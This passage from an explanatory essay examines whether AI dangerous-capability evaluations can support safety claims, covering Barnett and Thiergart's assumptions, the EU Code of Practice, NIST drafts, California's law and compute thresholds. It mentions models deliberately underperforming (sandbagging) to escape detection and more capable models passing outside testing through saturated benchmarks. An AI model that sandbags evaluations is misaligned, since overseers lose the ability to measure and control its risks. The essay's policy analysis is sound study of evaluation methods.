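They conclude from this that regulators should require developers to publish a list of their assumptions with a justification for each, unless publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review the list. Development and certain releases would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justification was inadequate.

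For an existing model, they discuss three assumptions: that evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

Test tasks have to be stand-ins, or proxies, because nobody can let a model carry out a real attack to see if it succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart say that a proxy can rule out danger only if success on it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. In symbols, if $D$ means that a model can do the dangerous task and $P$ means that it can do the proxy, the evaluator needs

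$$D \Rightarrow P, \quad \text{so that} \quad \text{not } P \Rightarrow \text{not } D$$

Suppose the danger is that a model breaks into a power company's computers, and the proxy tests whether it can write code that exploits a known software flaw. A model that fails the proxy might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password. The proxy would then be a poor safety test, even if it measured coding skill perfectly.

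Small doubts about necessity or elicitation can greatly affect how much a failed proxy lowers the estimated chance of danger. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and an incapable model always fails the proxy. A failure lowers the chance of danger to $0.02/0.82$, or about 2.4%, if a dangerous model would fail 10% of the time, but only to about 11% if it would fail half the time.

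Easier proxy tasks are more likely to test skills that the dangerous task requires. A model that can't write simple programs, for example, almost certainly can't write complicated malicious ones. But models pass the easy proxies first, so evaluators have to move to harder ones, which test skills that are less certain to be necessary for the dangerous task. Saturation can therefore weaken the safety argument even when someone makes a good new benchmark.

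Predicting whether the next model will be dangerous takes more assumptions. Developers look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if a test can catch the precursor before the dangerous ability appears. Suppose developers test a model after 1 and 2 units of training computation, and the precursor appears at 1.1 and the dangerous ability at 1.65. The first test finds neither, and by the second the model already has both. A test at 1.5 would have caught the precursor first, but nobody knows how to predict the gap between the two abilities. Developers also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and methods, and forecast its effects accurately.

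### Could developers meet that standard?

The most serious objection is that few of these assumptions can be justified today, so the rule might stop most advanced AI development at once. Barnett and Thiergart largely agree that few can be justified. They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about misuse by people, since evaluators can study what attackers know and test a model with better access than attackers have. But they don't see how to justify the assumption that testing has brought out the full capabilities of a model that might act on its own, because the model could use methods no human has thought of or deliberately underperform.

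They reply that weak justification is a reason to stop, not to trust the tests. Developers should still run evaluations for the useful information they provide, but shouldn't cite them as proof of safety. This argument holds if a mistake could be catastrophic and the tests are the main evidence, but it is less convincing when a company has other protections. Under V&V 40, a company that can't validate a simulation well enough may add other evidence so that it relies less on the simulation. Regulators could similarly accept a weakly justified test if strong safeguards would limit the harm from an undetected ability, though someone would then have to test the safeguards.

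Cost is a weaker objection, at least to the list itself. Developers already have to choose a token budget and tools, and explaining in writing why they think these are adequate would cost little compared with training a leading model. Gathering new evidence for each assumption would cost much more and could favour large companies. A regulator could reduce this burden by applying the full requirement only to high-risk models and letting developers reuse justifications that still hold.

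The choice of reviewer is harder. A reviewer whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, and few outsiders have both the skill and the access to judge these tests. A regulator could choose the reviewer, or do some of the work itself, as NRC staff do when they run their own reactor calculations. Even good reviewers can miss an assumption that everyone shares. Barnett and Thiergart say their own list is incomplete, and it omits the assumptions that one agent is the right unit to test and that the test environment is sealed. Disclosure would still help, because other researchers could challenge the assumptions a developer had relied on, and the case for it is considerably stronger than the case for an automatic halt.

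### What the EU's code requires of tests

The European Union comes closest to regulating the validity of the tests. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) noted that the EU was then the only jurisdiction with such a requirement, and that no standards existed for the quality of the evaluations.

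Companies that sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) agree to conduct evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". The code divides this into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov and colleagues had proposed the same three qualities, along with a fourth. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and "free from methodological shortcomings". External validity means that results are good enough "to be used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company can support a claim of external validity by documenting how its test environment differs from the real world.

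Several requirements address assumptions that newer models have broken. Companies must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as relevant attackers could, using scaffolds and tools equivalent to those they expect customers to use. They must also try to minimise sandbagging and give evaluators enough computing power for long runs and reruns. Evaluators should have enough time, usually at least 20 business days, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score.

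Before going ahead with a model, the company must determine that its risks are acceptable with a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that kept a record of how its past test results compared with later use could use that record to set the margin. But the code gives no number or formula, whereas the NRC compares uncertainty with a fixed temperature limit.

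Companies must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if a company searches early but can't find any, in which case it must account for the extra uncertainty. The second covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the company must have no other reason to expect more risk. This exception is risky if the benchmarks are saturated or the token budget is too small, because a more capable model could then get the same score and avoid outside testing. However, under the code, companies must also allow a sufficiently wide margin for measurement errors, so a careful AI Office could refuse a comparison that relies on a saturated test.

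The AI Office checks compliance, mainly through the reports that companies send it before releasing a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way, and signing doesn't prove that a company complies. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

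The code does not adopt Barnett and Thiergart's full proposal. Companies must justify many of their choices and consider the limitations of their tests, but they don't have to publish a list of every important assumption. An unjustified assumption should widen the safety margin, but it doesn't automatically stop development. The company is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

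### Guidance in the United States

NIST cannot enforce its guidance on benchmarks. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft for "voluntary adoption" by organisations that test AI systems. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. Nobody checks whether evaluators follow it, although a government agency or company could make compliance a condition of buying an AI system.

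The draft asks evaluators to define their objective and then select benchmarks that meet it, which is similar to starting from the context of use. Researchers at Princeton University commented that the draft should also treat reliability as an objective, because average accuracy isn't enough. A customer-service agent that gets 90% of cases right might fail on the same 10% every time or fail unpredictably, and a company would need different safeguards for each.

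NIST released another draft in August 2026, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. The international guidance from NAAIMES (2026) does not cover how to interpret results or test agents, though it says many of its practices apply to agents. It refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for details of scaffolds and sealed environments.

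California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is binding. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous abilities and the use of third parties to assess risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

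The law sets no standard for the validity of the tests. A developer could openly describe a weak method, follow it exactly and comply. However, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that cited a score it knew to be wrong might violate the law. Outsiders who find a fault therefore have a good reason to tell the company promptly and in writing.

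### Training compute as a legal threshold

The law has to identify which models need these tests before any of the tests apply. The EU and California both use the number of operations in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has high-impact capabilities. GPT-4 had apparently already exceeded that threshold, according to The Decoder. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

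These thresholds write a modelling assumption into law, namely that models below the line are unlikely to have the most dangerous abilities. The assumption weakens as developers find ways to get more from each calculation. If a given ability takes $C$ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, the ability will fall below a threshold $T$ after

$$t = \frac{\log(C/T)}{\log g} \text{ years}$$

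With $C = 10^{26}$, $T = 10^{25}$ and an assumed $g$ of 3, that takes about 2.1 years. After that, a model trained with less compute than even the EU's threshold could have an ability that once required compute at California's threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, those models are below the state's threshold. Anthropic would still have to publish a framework if it had trained any model above the threshold, but it wouldn't have to publish the risk summary for each model below it.

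There is still a good case for keeping compute thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when no model exists to test. A model can't lower the figure by sandbagging, and a poor scaffold or a small token budget doesn't affect it. Large training runs are also a sensible place to look for danger, because more compute still tends to make a model more capable when the methods are the same. Lawmakers use the figure only to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, so it doesn't have to predict danger precisely.

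A threshold does need regular revision, though, and lowering it enough to catch every efficient model would also catch many harmless ones. The EU's approach is more flexible than a fixed threshold. A developer whose model exceeds $10^{25}$ can argue that it doesn't belong in the category, and the European Commission can add models below that level. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only legislators can make them. The Commission's power to add smaller models seems the better way to keep up with improving efficiency. To use it well, officials need to notice when a small model is unusually capable, which usually requires someone's evaluation harness.
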